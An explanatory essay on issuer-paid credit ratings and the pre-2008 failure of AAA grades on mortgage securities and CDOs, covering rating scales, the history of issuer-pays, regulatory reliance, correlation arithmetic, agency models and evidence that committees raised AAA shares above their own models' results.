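# Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings: Why Conflicted Expert Certification Failed Before 2008, and What It Suggests for Certifying AI

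## What a credit rating certifies and who pays for it

A credit rating is an opinion, expressed in a few letters, on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Companies, governments and banks borrow by selling bonds, which are promises to repay a sum with interest. Rating agencies grade these bonds from AAA, the safest, down to D, for debts already in default. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. Each is a certifier, an expert third party whose judgment others rely on because they cannot assess the risk themselves.

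Since the 1970s the agencies have earned most of their money from issuers, the companies and banks that sell the debt. Under this arrangement, known as issuer-pays, the issuer chooses the agency and pays its fee, and investors read the grade for free. In the years before the 2008 crisis the agencies gave their top grade to thousands of securities built from American home loans, then soon cut many of those grades sharply. Lawrence White (2010), in *Markets*, argued that regulators had helped to make such failures seriously harmful by requiring financial institutions to use the agencies' judgments, which pushed three firms to the center of the US bond market.

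### The rating scale

Moody's writes its top grade Aaa, while S&P and Fitch write AAA. Most lower letter grades split into notches, such as S&P's A+, A and A-, which correspond to Moody's A1, A2 and A3. Bonds rated BBB- or above (Baa3 on Moody's scale) are investment grade, and those rated lower are speculative grade, or junk. S&P Global Ratings (2025) defines a AAA borrower's capacity to pay as "extremely strong" and a BBB borrower's as adequate but more easily weakened by a bad economy. S&P uses CC when it regards default as a virtual certainty. Most speculative-grade borrowers pay in any given year. In 2024, 3.9 percent of such companies worldwide defaulted, according to S&P Global's *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025).

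The letters do not measure quite the same thing at each agency. S&P and Fitch base their ratings on the probability of default, the chance that the borrower fails to pay what it owes. Moody's bases its ratings on expected loss, which also counts how much investors lose when that happens:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the investment lost in a default

Two bonds can have the same 2 percent chance of defaulting within five years but different expected losses. If good collateral backs the first, its holders might lose only 10 percent of their money in a default, while holders of the second would lose 60 percent. The expected losses would then be 0.2 percent and 1.2 percent. On Moody's benchmarks, the first bond would be rated A2 and the second Baa3, which is four notches lower and the lowest investment-grade rating.

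In practice the methods overlap. S&P's rating of a particular bond may take some account of where its holders would rank among creditors if the borrower went bankrupt, and Fitch often includes expected recovery in its ratings of individual issues, according to its *Rating Definitions* (2022). Moody's may limit how far low losses in default can raise a pooled security's rating, typically to three to five notches above what the default probability alone would earn (*Rating Symbols and Definitions*, 2023). Investors and regulators tended to overlook these details and treat the agencies' grades as roughly equivalent, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a preliminary report by staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to study the crisis.

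The same staff reproduced the benchmarks that Moody's uses to rate pooled securities such as mortgage bonds. Each benchmark is the maximum expected loss over five years. The table gives the benchmark for the middle notch of each grade.

| Credit quality | Moody's | S&P | Five-year ceiling on expected loss | On a $1 million bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Aaa | AAA | 0.0016% | $16 |
| High | Aa2 | AA | 0.0374% | $374 |
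| Strong | A2 | A | 0.2569% | $2,569 |
| Adequate | Baa2 | BBB | 0.8690% | $8,690 |
| Possible credit risk | Ba2 | BB | 4.6255% | $46,255 |
| Significant credit risk | B2 | B | 11.3905% | $113,905 |
| High credit risk | Caa2 | CCC | 26.8125% | $268,125 |

The steps between ratings are very uneven. S&P says AA borrowers differ from AAA ones "only to a small degree", yet on Moody's benchmarks an Aa2 bond may carry 23 times the expected loss of an Aaa bond, and a Baa3 bond, still investment grade, about a thousand times. The expected loss for an Aaa bond, 0.0016 percent over five years, is also too small to check easily against experience. If a default costs holders half their money, that figure implies about one default among 31,000 bonds.

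The $16 figure is a standard that Moody's chose, and it is stricter than what its own Aaa companies had achieved. Moody's drew up its benchmark table in 1989, using corporate defaults since 1970. It matched the ten-year default rates for four mid-range grades to the historical record, set the rates for Aaa and Aa2 below their historical levels, and interpolated the rest. By 2023 it had never published a revision.

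Moody's now stresses that its ratings rank credit risk and do not target any particular loss rate. It argues that if they did, it would have to regrade large parts of the market whenever the economy turned, then reverse the changes. But a pre-crisis edition of its definitions described its long-term ratings as "intended to be measures of expected loss". If a rating is only a rank, no loss rate on Aaa bonds can prove the grade wrong so long as Aa bonds do worse. For pooled securities, though, the models require actual numbers, and the benchmarks provide a standard that a rating can fail to meet.

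### Why investors rely on a certifier

A fund manager could study the borrower instead of looking up the grade, but many do not, mostly for sensible reasons. Pension funds and university endowments often lack the staff to analyze every security they buy, and if they all tried, they would repeat one another's work. In a later article, White made the same point about lenders, arguing that smaller and less specialized ones may have too little expertise or business to justify handling the data themselves. Issuers also give the agencies private information that investors do not see.

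The gap was wider for securities built from mortgages. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff quoted Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's, who said that loan-by-loan data were "generally not available to investors" and that many investors could not understand the methods of analysis, which often used advanced statistics. Investors in that position cannot catch a bad rating by redoing the analysis, so they have to wait to see whether the bond pays, and problems with a top-rated bond may take years to appear.

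Some firms assessed risk with their own models but were still exposed to rating changes. AIG, an insurer that sold protection against losses on mortgage securities, used internal models to decide how much exposure to accept. But its contracts let counterparties demand collateral after a downgrade, and those demands helped bring about its government rescue. Clauses tying a borrower's obligations to its rating were common. In a 2004 survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, 87 percent of responding organizations with debt outstanding, most of them large corporations, said they had been required to maintain a specified rating from at least one recognized agency.

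The agencies disclaim much of this role. S&P Global Ratings tells users not to rely on its ratings for any investment decision, and says that it performs no audit and accepts no duty to verify the information it receives. Moody's expects investors to study every security themselves, but an investor able to do that would have little use for a rating. The wording has a legal purpose. White remarked that the agencies prefer the word "opinion" because it makes them sound more like the kind of speaker the First Amendment protects. US courts accepted the First Amendment argument in several cases. In 1999, when federal regulators were relying on the agencies' ratings, one judge called an investor's reliance on the same ratings "not reasonable".

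### From investor-pays to issuer-pays

For about sixty years, the agencies sold ratings to the people who used them. John Moody published a book of ratings of US railroad bonds in 1909 and added utilities and industrial companies the next year. Poor's Publishing Company followed in 1916, Standard Statistics in 1922 and Fitch in 1924. Poor's and Standard merged in 1941. Under this investor-pays model, an agency's income depended on whether investors thought its ratings were worth buying.

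Rating agencies replaced the investor-pays model within a few years. Moody's began charging the issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974 (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*). There are several explanations for the change, and some fit these dates better than others.

Copying is the most familiar explanation for why agencies began charging issuers instead of investors. A published rating is a public good, because people who never paid for it can use it too. Photocopiers made this easy, as the legal scholar Bush explained in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, and an investor could even infer the rating from the bond's market price without buying the agency's manual. Each leak could lose the agency a sale. The bond market was also growing larger and more complex, and subscriptions did not bring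 in enough to pay the staff needed to cover it. Issuers, by contrast, want every possible buyer to see the rating, because better-informed investors will pay more for a sound bond. They can also pass the fee on as a cost of the deal.

Another account begins with the Penn Central railroad, which collapsed in June 1970 and defaulted on short-term debt that investors had treated as safe. On this account, the default made investors nervous, and issuers became willing to pay for an outside opinion to reassure them. That fits the timing of Moody's switch, which came the same year, but does less to explain why S&P waited four more years.

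Regulation may also have encouraged issuers to pay. Where the law steers banks or insurers toward rated bonds, an issuer without a rating loses those buyers, so it has the most to gain from getting one. But US bank regulators had used ratings since 1931 without any change in who paid, and the federal rule that gave the agencies official status came in 1975, after Moody's and S&P had both switched to charging issuers. S&P may have anticipated that rule, since regulators had been working on it since 1973. Still, regulation is a better explanation for why issuers kept paying than for why they started.

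Bush also points out that issuers that hire an agency give it confidential information as well as fees. When investors paid, the agencies worked from public information, and their ratings did no better than other measures of credit risk. From 2000 to 2010, US securities rules exempted the agencies from the ban on selective disclosure, so companies could tell them things they had not told the public.

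Which explanation is right affects how easily anyone could undo the change. If copying ended the old model, it would also reduce the income of any new agency that sold its ratings to investors. If the cause was a temporary panic after Penn Central, investor-pays may have been viable all along. The market has shown little sign of returning to investor-pays. In 2011, issuer-pays accounted for 99 percent of the outstanding ratings from agencies that US regulators recognize, according to Bush, and only a few small firms still relied on investors' subscriptions. Moody's discloses that most issuers agree to pay before it assigns a rating, with fees from $1,000 to about $5 million.

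The change also gave issuers a lever. An issuer that dislikes a grade can take its next bond to another agency.

### How the law came to depend on ratings

The first rule came in 1931, during the Depression, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, let banks carry publicly traded bonds at book value only if the bonds were rated BBB or better. Banks had to value lower-rated bonds at a discount. In 1951 state insurance regulators, through their national association, began to require more capital from insurers that held lower-rated bonds. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses first, and owners generally prefer to put up less of it.

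The turning point came in 1975, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, changed the minimum capital it required of broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for themselves and their clients. Firms needed more capital if they held riskier bonds, and the SEC used ratings to measure the risk. Officials foresaw that firms would look for high ratings to save money, and that some agency would supply them. The SEC therefore counted only the ratings of agencies it had designated as a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", or NRSRO. Moody's, S&P and Fitch received the designation at the start. Four more agencies obtained it between 1982 and 1991, but Fitch merged with three of them, and by 2000 the only major agencies left were the original three.

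The SEC's main requirement was that the heaviest users of ratings already regard the applicant as credible and reliable, though it also examined the applicant's finances, organization and internal processes. This requirement was hard for a newcomer to meet because its ratings did not yet count for regulatory purposes. Congress did not put the procedure into statute until the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006, which took effect in June 2007. The act gave the SEC its first powers to oversee the agencies but forbade it to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, a prohibition that still stands. SEC staff (2025) counted ten registered NRSROs at the end of 2024 and warned that registration is not a "seal of approval".

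Meanwhile, legislators and regulators wrote ratings into a series of rules. A 1984 law let federally chartered institutions invest in mortgage-related securities if an NRSRO had rated them in one of its top two grades. In 1989 Congress barred savings associations from buying corporate bonds below investment grade, and the government let pension funds buy asset-backed securities rated A or higher. The SEC limited money market funds to securities with high short-term ratings from two NRSROs, or unrated securities of similar quality.

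The most important rule for mortgage securities came in 2001, when US bank regulators tied the capital that banks must hold against pooled securities to each security's rating. A bank that needed $1 of capital for a AAA or AA security needed $5 for a BBB security of the same size and $10 for a BB one. The Basel II standards, which the European Union adopted in 2006, applied the same approach to banks abroad. A high rating now brought a regulatory benefit as well as information about risk, and on one view this made the agencies less dependent on being right.

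### Mortgage securities and the collapse of top grades

A residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS) depends on the monthly payments of a pool of households, rather than on one company as a railroad bond does. The bank arranging the deal puts home loans into a legal entity created for the purpose, which sells bonds and pays the bondholders from the households' payments. The bank takes the issuer's role in choosing the rating agencies and making sure they are paid. Most RMBS carried more than one rating, and by 2007 Moody's and S&P were each rating over 90 percent of new ones.

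The bonds come in slices called tranches, which take losses in a fixed order. Holders of the senior tranches are paid first and take losses last, and in return they accept the lowest interest. The mezzanine tranches rank below the senior ones, and the equity tranche ranks last. The equity tranche usually has no rating, and its holders receive whatever is left over and take the first losses. In the typical deal that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff described, 80 percent of the bonds are AAA, 15 percent are AA or A, 3 percent are BBB, and the last 2 percent are BB or equity. If such a deal were backed by $100 million of loans, losses on the loans would have to pass $20 million before a AAA holder lost anything.

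A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) pools other debts, often the BBB tranches of many different RMBS, and divides that pool into new tranches. In the staff's example of a CDO built from these medium-grade BBB tranches, 76 percent of the new bonds are rated AAA. Those AAA ratings are justified only if the underlying pools do not all fail together.

Between 2000 and 2007 Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of RMBS, in 72,461 tranches, and $736 billion of CDOs built from such securities. By value, 90 percent of the RMBS and 84 percent of the CDOs received Aaa. Suppose again that a default costs holders half their money. By Moody's own benchmark, the 42,625 Aaa tranches of RMBS should then have produced one or two defaults in five years. Instead, most of the Aaa tranches issued in 2006 had been downgraded by the middle of 2009, and many had defaulted. Moody's had been grading bonds for almost a century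 and charging issuers for more than thirty years, and its grades were worth paying for only while other people believed them, so it seemed to have every reason to get them right. Either its analysts did not know how risky the securities were, or they had grounds to suspect it and gave the grades anyway, and nobody can tell which from the grades alone.

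## How risky loans became top-rated bonds, and how small errors undid them

An honest error could have ruined thousands of top-rated bonds at once. Pooling and tranching can turn risky loans into a safe bond, but the bond's safety depends on how much the loans tend to default together, which nobody can observe directly. Analysts who misjudged this slightly would have repeated the mistake in every deal they rated.

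### The arithmetic of two loans

Suppose two loans each pay back $1 or nothing, and each has a 10 percent chance of defaulting. A bank pools them and sells two bonds against the pool, each promising $1. The junior bond absorbs the first dollar of losses, so it fails if either loan defaults. The senior bond fails only if both loans default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent.

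Loans are rarely independent, since a recession or a fall in house prices hurts many borrowers together. Default correlation, written ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 when the defaults are independent and 1 when the loans always default together. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, define it in a way that gives this formula for two loans with the same default probability p:

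chance that both default = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

| Default correlation (ρ) | Senior bond fails | Junior bond fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two chances always add up to 20 percent, because tranching moves losses from one bond to the other without removing any. A rise in correlation from 0 to 0.2 nearly triples the senior bond's risk without changing the risk of any single loan, so an analyst who studied the loans one at a time would not detect it.

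The bank can repeat the process with the junior bonds, which cautious investors do not want. Each junior bond fails 19 percent of the time. If the bank combines two of them from separate pools, and all the loans are independent, the new senior bond fails only 3.6 percent of the time, which makes it safer than the original loans.

Each round also compounds mistakes. If two senior bonds from separate pools each have a 1 percent chance of failing, a new senior bond that fails only if both of them do has a 0.01 percent chance. But if the loans default 20 percent of the time instead of 10, the first-round senior bonds fail 4 percent of the time, four times as often as expected, and the second-round bond fails 0.16 percent of the time, sixteen times as often as expected.

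### Pools of pools

Coval and colleagues tested the same effect on a more realistic scale. They simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years and returned half its value if it did, which would put its rating just below investment grade. In every pool the junior tranche took the first 6 percent of losses, the mezzanine tranche took the next 6 percent, and the senior tranche took the rest. The researchers then put the 40 mezzanine tranches into a CDO and divided it at the same points. To link the defaults they used a copula, the industry's standard statistical model for this purpose, with a correlation of 0.20 within each pool and none between pools. (The copula's correlation is on a different scale from ρ.)

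The mezzanine tranches earned only BBB-, but in the CDO built from them, everything protected from the first 6 percent of losses earned AAA. The table shows how the ratings changed when the researchers altered one assumption at a time. It omits the plus and minus signs on ratings.

| Tranche | Original assumptions | Default probability 7.5% | Default probability 10% | Default probability 12.5% | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.60 |
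|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, mezzanine | BBB | B | CCC | CC | BB | B |
| Pool, senior | AAA | AAA | A | BBB | A | BBB |
| CDO, mezzanine | AAA | BBB | Below the scale | Below the scale | B | C |
| CDO, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | B | AAA | AAA |

At a default probability of 7.5 percent, the underlying bonds would still be rated BB, but the CDO's mezzanine tranche would fall from AAA to BBB. At 10 percent, that tranche would lose half its expected payoff, and the senior tranche of an ordinary pool would drop to A even though its expected payoff would fall by only 0.01 percent. The top grades allow so little loss that a bond can lose its rating and still be fairly safe.

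The CDO is more fragile because it holds only mezzanine tranches. In the simulation, each of these tranches loses nothing until more than 12 of the 100 bonds in its pool default, and it is worthless once 24 have. A modest rise in defaults pushes many pools past 12 defaults at the same time, so many of the CDO's holdings lose value together.

The BBB tranches of real mortgage deals were even thinner. Hull (2010), in *Credit Ratings and the Securitization of Subprime Mortgages*, described a 2006 deal with three of them, each about 1 percent of the pool. The safest of the three would lose everything if mortgage losses passed 4.35 percent.

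With tranches this thin, the share of defaulted debt that lenders recover matters as much as the number of defaults. Suppose a tranche covers losses between 4 and 5 percent of the pool, and 14 percent of the loans default. If lenders recover 75 percent of what those borrowers owe, the pool loses 3.5 percent and the tranche loses nothing. If they recover 60 percent, the pool loses 5.6 percent and the tranche is wiped out. A company that defaults on a BBB bond, by contrast, usually repays part of it, so a pool of BBB tranches behaves quite differently from a pool of BBB corporate bonds, even if both have the same average risk.

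Hull and Alan White also calculated how much loss protection a tranche would need to keep its chance of any loss below 0.1 percent, the historical five-year default rate for AAA bonds. They first assumed a 10 percent default rate, 75 percent recovery and a copula correlation of 0.20, which meant that an RMBS tranche needed 13.6 percent of the pool beneath it. Real AAA tranches typically had 15 to 25 percent, and Hull concluded that their ratings were "not totally unreasonable". Under some of the harsher models, however, a tranche needed more than 40 percent.

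The AAA tranches of CDOs made from BBB tranches needed much more protection. On the same assumptions, they needed about 40 percent even if only a twentieth of the correlation came from causes that affected every pool, and 95 percent if half of it did. The typical CDO that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff described had 24 percent. That would have been enough if the default rate was 5 percent (about the highest that subprime loans had reached by 2006), the correlation was only 0.10, and no more than a quarter of that correlation was common to all pools. If half was common, the AAA tranches would have needed 36 percent.

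The safety of the CDO's top tranches therefore depended on how much the pools had in common. Hull pointed out that if each mortgage pool already drew on borrowers across the country, combining the pools would add almost no diversification. In the extreme case, all the BBB tranches survive or fail together, and every tranche of the CDO deserves the same BBB rating. Coval and colleagues had assumed no correlation between pools, so their simulation, if anything, makes the CDO look safer than it was.

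The outcome matches this arithmetic well. Of the Aaa tranches issued in 2006, just under 10 percent of those from RMBS and more than 80 percent of those from CDOs had missed promised principal payments by mid-2009, according to the commission's staff.

### How Moody's rated a mortgage bond

The staff pieced together Moody's method for rating subprime RMBS from about 1996 to the end of 2006, using the agency's public documents. Analysts used formulas based on past mortgages to estimate likely losses from each loan's features, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. This gave an average loss for the pool over its lifetime, which they adjusted for the quality of the lender and the outlook for local housing markets.

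Next they estimated how much the actual loss might differ from the average, assuming less variation for pools that were large or geographically spread out. They fitted a lognormal curve, which puts most outcomes near the average but has a long tail of large losses. For each tranche, they took every possible loss beyond its protection, multiplied it by its probability and added up the results. They then calculated how much this expected loss would reduce the bond's yield and looked up the corresponding grade. Finally, a committee voted on the rating.

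The expected loss was sensitive to the data. In one of Moody's sample pools, raising the average ratio of loan to house value by 10 percentage points increased the expected loss from 0.82 to 1.39 percent. In a riskier pool, it rose from 2.96 to 4.76 percent. An overoptimistic appraisal could lower the estimate by a similar amount. An $80,000 loan on a house appraised at $100,000 covers 80 percent of its value, but if the house is really worth $89,000, the loan covers about 90 percent.

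In 2003 Moody's introduced a model called M3 for safer types of mortgages. It ran each pool through 1,250 simulated economic paths, with different interest rates, state unemployment rates and state house prices. Across these paths, house prices rose by about 4 percent a year on average. Moody's didn't begin to phase in a subprime version until late 2006, so it had rated most of the subprime bonds issued in 2005 and 2006 with the older method, in which the housing outlook was one adjustment among many.

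Roger Stein, who led the team that built the subprime version, described how it worked in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Key Excerpts from FCIC Staff Interview of Roger Stein* (2010). When the team fitted the model to historical data, the losses came out lower than Moody's mortgage analysts thought right, so the team changed the settings until the losses matched the analysts' views. One change was to assume that fewer borrowers would pay off their loans early, since a loan that has been paid off cannot default. To set the protection for a Aaa tranche, the model multiplied the loss on the worst of the 1,250 paths by more than two. That multiplier also came from the analysts' judgment because, Stein said, the historical data "provided no guidance".

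This is some of the better evidence for sincerity, since a team that wanted to please issuers could have left the lower figures alone. In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, Moody's chief executive likewise told the Senate that between 2003 and 2006 the agency had steadily raised its loss expectations for subprime pools and the protection it required. But both men were defending their own firm's work, and standards can tighten more slowly than loans deteriorate.

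Fitch's model depended even more plainly on rising prices. Coval and colleagues recount a March 2007 conference call in which Fitch told an investment firm that its model assumed house prices would grow by a low or mid single-digit percentage each year, as they had for 50 years. The model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for long, and would break down completely if they fell by 1 or 2 percent for an extended period, in which case the damage might reach AA or AAA tranches. By early 2009 US house prices had fallen 31 percent from their peak.

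### How Moody's rated a CDO

Moody's based its CDO ratings on the ratings of the bonds in the pool, without re-examining the underlying mortgages. Analysts used each bond's rating to look up a default probability, and assumed a recovery rate based on the bond's type, rating and tranche thickness. They added assumptions about correlation, calculated the range of possible losses for the pool, and applied the CDO's payment rules to find the expected loss on each tranche. The modeled rating was the highest one whose benchmark the tranche met. If analysts had rated the mortgage bonds too high, that error carried over directly into the CDO's ratings.

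Until 2005, Moody's handled correlation by replacing the real pool with a smaller number of imaginary bonds that defaulted independently. It called that number the diversity score. Gary Witt, a former managing director in Moody's CDO group, gave an example in *Statement of Gary Witt* (2010). A CDO holds 100 BBB bonds of $1 million each and has a senior tranche of $70 million. With a diversity score of 10, the model treats the pool as ten independent bonds of $10 million, each with a 5 percent chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The senior tranche loses money only if more than three of them default. The probability of that is about 1 in 900, which would earn the tranche a rating of roughly Aa2. With the same bonds and protection but a diversity score of 20, the probability is 1 in 30,000 and the tranche is "clearly Aaa".

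The diversity score came from assumed default correlations. Moody's set these at 14 percent for two mortgage bonds of the same type, 3 to 10.75 percent for most mortgage bonds of different types, and zero between home mortgages and commercial ones. Witt understood the figures to be "educated guesses" based on conversations with the agency's analysts, because so few such bonds had ever defaulted. As a rule of thumb, the score could not exceed 1 divided by the correlation, so a CDO holding only one type of mortgage bond could score at most about 7.

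In June 2005 Moody's switched to a copula and a new set of correlations, which Witt believed came from a more systematic study of data. For bonds issued a year apart, the correlation was 27 percent between two subprime mortgage bonds and only 4 percent between a subprime and a prime one. These copula correlations can't be compared directly with the older figures. Still, by using 4 percent, Moody's gave little weight to the possibility of a nationwide fall in house prices, which would hurt both kinds of borrower. In Hull's extreme case, the correlation between two subprime bonds would have been 100 percent.

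Witt conceded that the correlations should have been higher, but thought much higher ones would have been hard to justify from the data at the time. In 2004 he had worked out a more cautious replacement for the diversity-score model. He wrote that he had not foreseen a fall in house prices and simply wanted a more accurate method for concentrated pools.

Moody's found how fragile the results were in March 2007, when it tested a hypothetical CDO that held only subprime RMBS. It assumed that a tenth of the bonds defaulted at once, with 20 percent recovery, and that the rest fell four notches. Moody's would then have had to downgrade every tranche, and those initially rated below AAA would have become junk.

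### Why more loans could not fill the gap

M3 drew on data from more than 500,000 mortgages, which seems plenty. But borrowers in the same years live through the same economy, so adding more of them reveals little about how loans perform in a bad one. The copula shows why. It gives each borrower a score that combines a shared part X, the state of the economy, with a part unique to that borrower, and the borrower defaults if the score is too low. In a very large pool, the individual parts average out:

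default rate = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √c × X) / √(1 − c)]

Here p is the long-run default probability, c is the copula correlation, and Φ is the function that turns a position on the normal curve into a probability. If p is 10 percent and c is 0.20, the default rate is about 8 percent in an average economy, where X is 0. At the edge of the worst 2 percent of economic conditions, where X is about −2.05, the default rate is 34 percent.

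Heitfield (2009) used these values in *The Past as Prologue* to compare a senior tranche with a single loan. Each had roughly a 0.9 percent chance of defaulting overall, so an agency that rates by default probability would grade them the same. In the worst 2 percent of conditions, the loan's chance of defaulting rose to 8 percent and the tranche's to 46 percent, because pooling had removed the risks specific to each borrower and concentrated the risk they shared.

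Heitfield, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, then simulated how accurately an analyst could estimate such a tranche's risk from past default rates. The simulation made the task easier than it would be in practice by assuming that the analyst had an unlimited number of loans and knew the correlation and recovery exactly. With 30 years of data, 90 percent of the estimates for a tranche with a true default probability of 0.91 percent fell between 0.34 and 1.81 percent. With five years, that range widened to between 0.03 and 3.50 percent. Estimating the tranche's risk as precisely as a single loan's took about six times as many years of data. Large-scale subprime lending was only about a decade old, and most of that decade had been a housing boom.

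A shortage of data can explain why the agencies' estimates were wrong, but not why they were confident enough to give AAA ratings. Coval and colleagues argued that the agencies could have built uncertainty about default rates and correlations into their calculations. Far fewer tranches would then have qualified for AAA. So if the ratings were honest errors, the analysts must have both used the wrong numbers and failed to see how little they knew.

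### A shared mistake, and what would count against it

Many others missed it too. All three major agencies used versions of the copula for CDOs, and so did banks. AIG trusted its own models enough to set aside no reserves against a fall in the value of the CDO tranches it insured. Citigroup promised to buy tens of billions of dollars of short-term CDO debt if other buyers disappeared, having concluded from its models that this was a remote possibility, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report. These firms stood to lose heavily if they were wrong, which suggests that they believed the securities were safe. But they were not fully independent judges, because the agencies' ratings had influenced the whole market and Citigroup paid its CDO traders for completing deals regardless of later losses.

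The danger was partly visible in advance. In October 2006 Moody's Economy.com, a sister company of the rating business, forecast that national house prices would probably fall in 2007, with double-digit declines in nearly 20 metropolitan areas. The downturn was much worse than forecast, but the forecast was enough to make a model that assumed steady growth look unsafe.

The number of failed bonds is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it seems, because thousands of failures caused by one fall in house prices are close to a single bad outcome. Stein made a similar point when he said that nobody can tell from "a single draw" whether a probability was right. The fact that almost all the errors favored issuers is also weak evidence, since a long boom would have made nearly every estimate too optimistic.

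Sincere mistakes can also have commercial causes. Witt recalled that his group's workload was growing by 50 percent a year and it had almost no capacity for serious research, yet his boss refused to pay an extra $20,000 to hire a strong quantitative analyst. An agency can neglect its models because doing so is profitable, even when its analysts believe the ratings they sign. Complexity also lets issuers choose among ratings that differ for honest reasons.

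But if innocent error were the whole explanation, the mistakes should not have depended on who was paying. Given comparable loans, an agency should have been as accurate for a bank that brought it dozens of deals as for a bank that brought it one. Agencies paid by investors should have made much the same errors from the same information. And when an agency departed from its own model's result, it should have shrunk the AAA tranche about as often as it enlarged it.

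## Telling inflated ratings from honest mistakes

A rating is inflated if, when issued, it is higher than the agency's own evidence and stated standards support. The definition leaves out how the bond later performs because that depends partly on luck.

Suppose an agency uses its model to calculate that a $100 million pool can support $70 million of AAA bonds, and it rates exactly that much AAA. If a rare disaster then causes losses, the bondholders had bad luck. If the model assumed too little default correlation, the agency made a modeling error. If an economist reruns the model years later with 2008 house prices and gets only $40 million, the rating looks wrong in hindsight, but nobody had those prices when the agency issued it. If the agency had instead rated $80 million AAA, with no good reason for the extra $10 million, the rating would have been inflated even if every bondholder was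 paid in full.

A committee can inflate a rating in this sense through carelessness or habit as well as to please a client, so proof that a rating was inflated does not establish why the committee inflated it.

Outsiders can look for inflation by comparing a rating with the agency's model, its published standards, or information it already had. A single departure from the model is weak evidence of inflation, because the agencies disclosed that their committees also weighed factors like legal documents and the experience of a CDO's manager. The evidence is stronger if most departures favor the issuer, legitimate factors do not explain them, and the bonds with the largest departures later perform worse.

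### Downgrades and missed payments

Staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission counted $2.5 trillion of RMBS and $564 billion of CDOs that were downgraded at least once between January 2007 and their report in June 2010. Moody's downgrades of pooled securities averaged 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008, whereas rating changes on corporate bonds in the downturn of 2000 to 2002 had averaged 1.8 notches downward. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that more than 11,000 of the downgrades were of securities rated AAA.

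The table shows what had happened by mid-2009 to securities that Moody's rated in 2006. The CDOs in the table held large amounts of RMBS.

| Issued in 2006 | Original rating | Downgraded | Missed principal payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMBS | Aaa | About 80% | Just under 10% |
| RMBS | Baa | Over 90% | Over 80% |
| CDOs | Aaa | Over 90% | Over 80% |
| CDOs | Baa | Over 90% | Over 90% |

Most research on rating inflation uses downgrades to measure how badly a bond turned out, but a downgrade is only a revised forecast. Far more Aaa RMBS were downgraded than missed payments, while for CDOs the two numbers were close.

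Bonds from the second half of 2007 did about as badly as those from 2006, although Moody's had adjusted its methods and had plenty of warning. By late February 2007, a price index for default insurance on recent BBB mortgage bonds had dropped from 100 to about 67 because investors expected many more defaults. On July 10, Moody's downgraded 399 subprime tranches, nearly all originally rated Baa or lower. It then rated another $119 billion of RMBS and gave Aaa to 90 percent of it, the same share as for 2000 to 2007 as a whole. It also rated another $51 billion of CDOs and gave Aaa to 88 percent, a slightly higher share than before.

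Moody's own forecasts help show which of these late ratings are suspicious. In April 2007 it predicted that losses on the loans behind 2006 subprime bonds would generally be 6 to 8 percent. Losses of that size would not reach an Aaa tranche with 20 percent of the deal beneath it, so the Aaa ratings on RMBS were at least consistent with what Moody's publicly expected. The forecast was too optimistic, but it soon embarrassed Moody's, which is some evidence that Moody's believed it when it was published.

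The same forecast is much harder to reconcile with top ratings for CDOs built from BBB tranches. In the 2006 deal that Hull described, mortgage losses above 4.35 percent would wipe out even the safest BBB tranche, unless surplus interest from the borrowers absorbed some of the losses first. But some of the late CDOs held higher-rated tranches, so we cannot tell from the 88 percent figure how many of the CDOs had inflated ratings.

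### Overriding the model

Internal documents have not settled how often the agencies went against their own analysis. The SEC examined more than two million of their emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. In the best known, an analyst worried that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, and added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, instead used model inputs, model results and final ratings from one of the three major agencies for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They did not name the agency, but their main measure was the "scenario default rate", a term that only S&P uses, as Reuters pointed out in *Raters ignored internal feedback during CDO frenzy* (2011).

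The scenario default rate for AAA is a level of losses on the pool so high that the model expects losses to exceed it no more often than a AAA bond may default. If the rate is 30 percent, the bottom 30 percent of the deal has to absorb those losses, and the model leaves room for 70 percent AAA:

model-implied AAA share = 1 − scenario default rate for AAA

adjustment = actual AAA share − model-implied AAA share

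On average, the model implied a AAA share of 63.4 percent, but the agency rated 75.5 percent AAA. This 12.1-point increase cut the protection beneath the AAA bonds by a third, from 36.6 to 24.5 percent of the deal. Honest corrections should have lowered the AAA share about as often as they raised it, but the committees raised it in 84 percent of cases.

The correlation between the model-implied AAA share and the actual share was only 0.49, so the model's results accounted for about a quarter of the variation in final AAA shares. The model itself was fairly ordinary. When Griffin and Tang fed the agency's average inputs into a simple simulation of their own, the results correlated at 0.82 with those of the agency's model.

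The largest additions went to the CDOs that had done worst in the model. In the bottom fifth, the model implied an AAA share of 42.6 percent and the agency added 26.8 points, for a total of 69.4 percent. In the top fifth, the average addition was close to zero, and 85.3 percent of the deal was AAA. The most extreme group was the bottom fifth of CDOs made from other CDOs, where the model implied an average AAA share of 29 percent and the agency allowed 76 percent.

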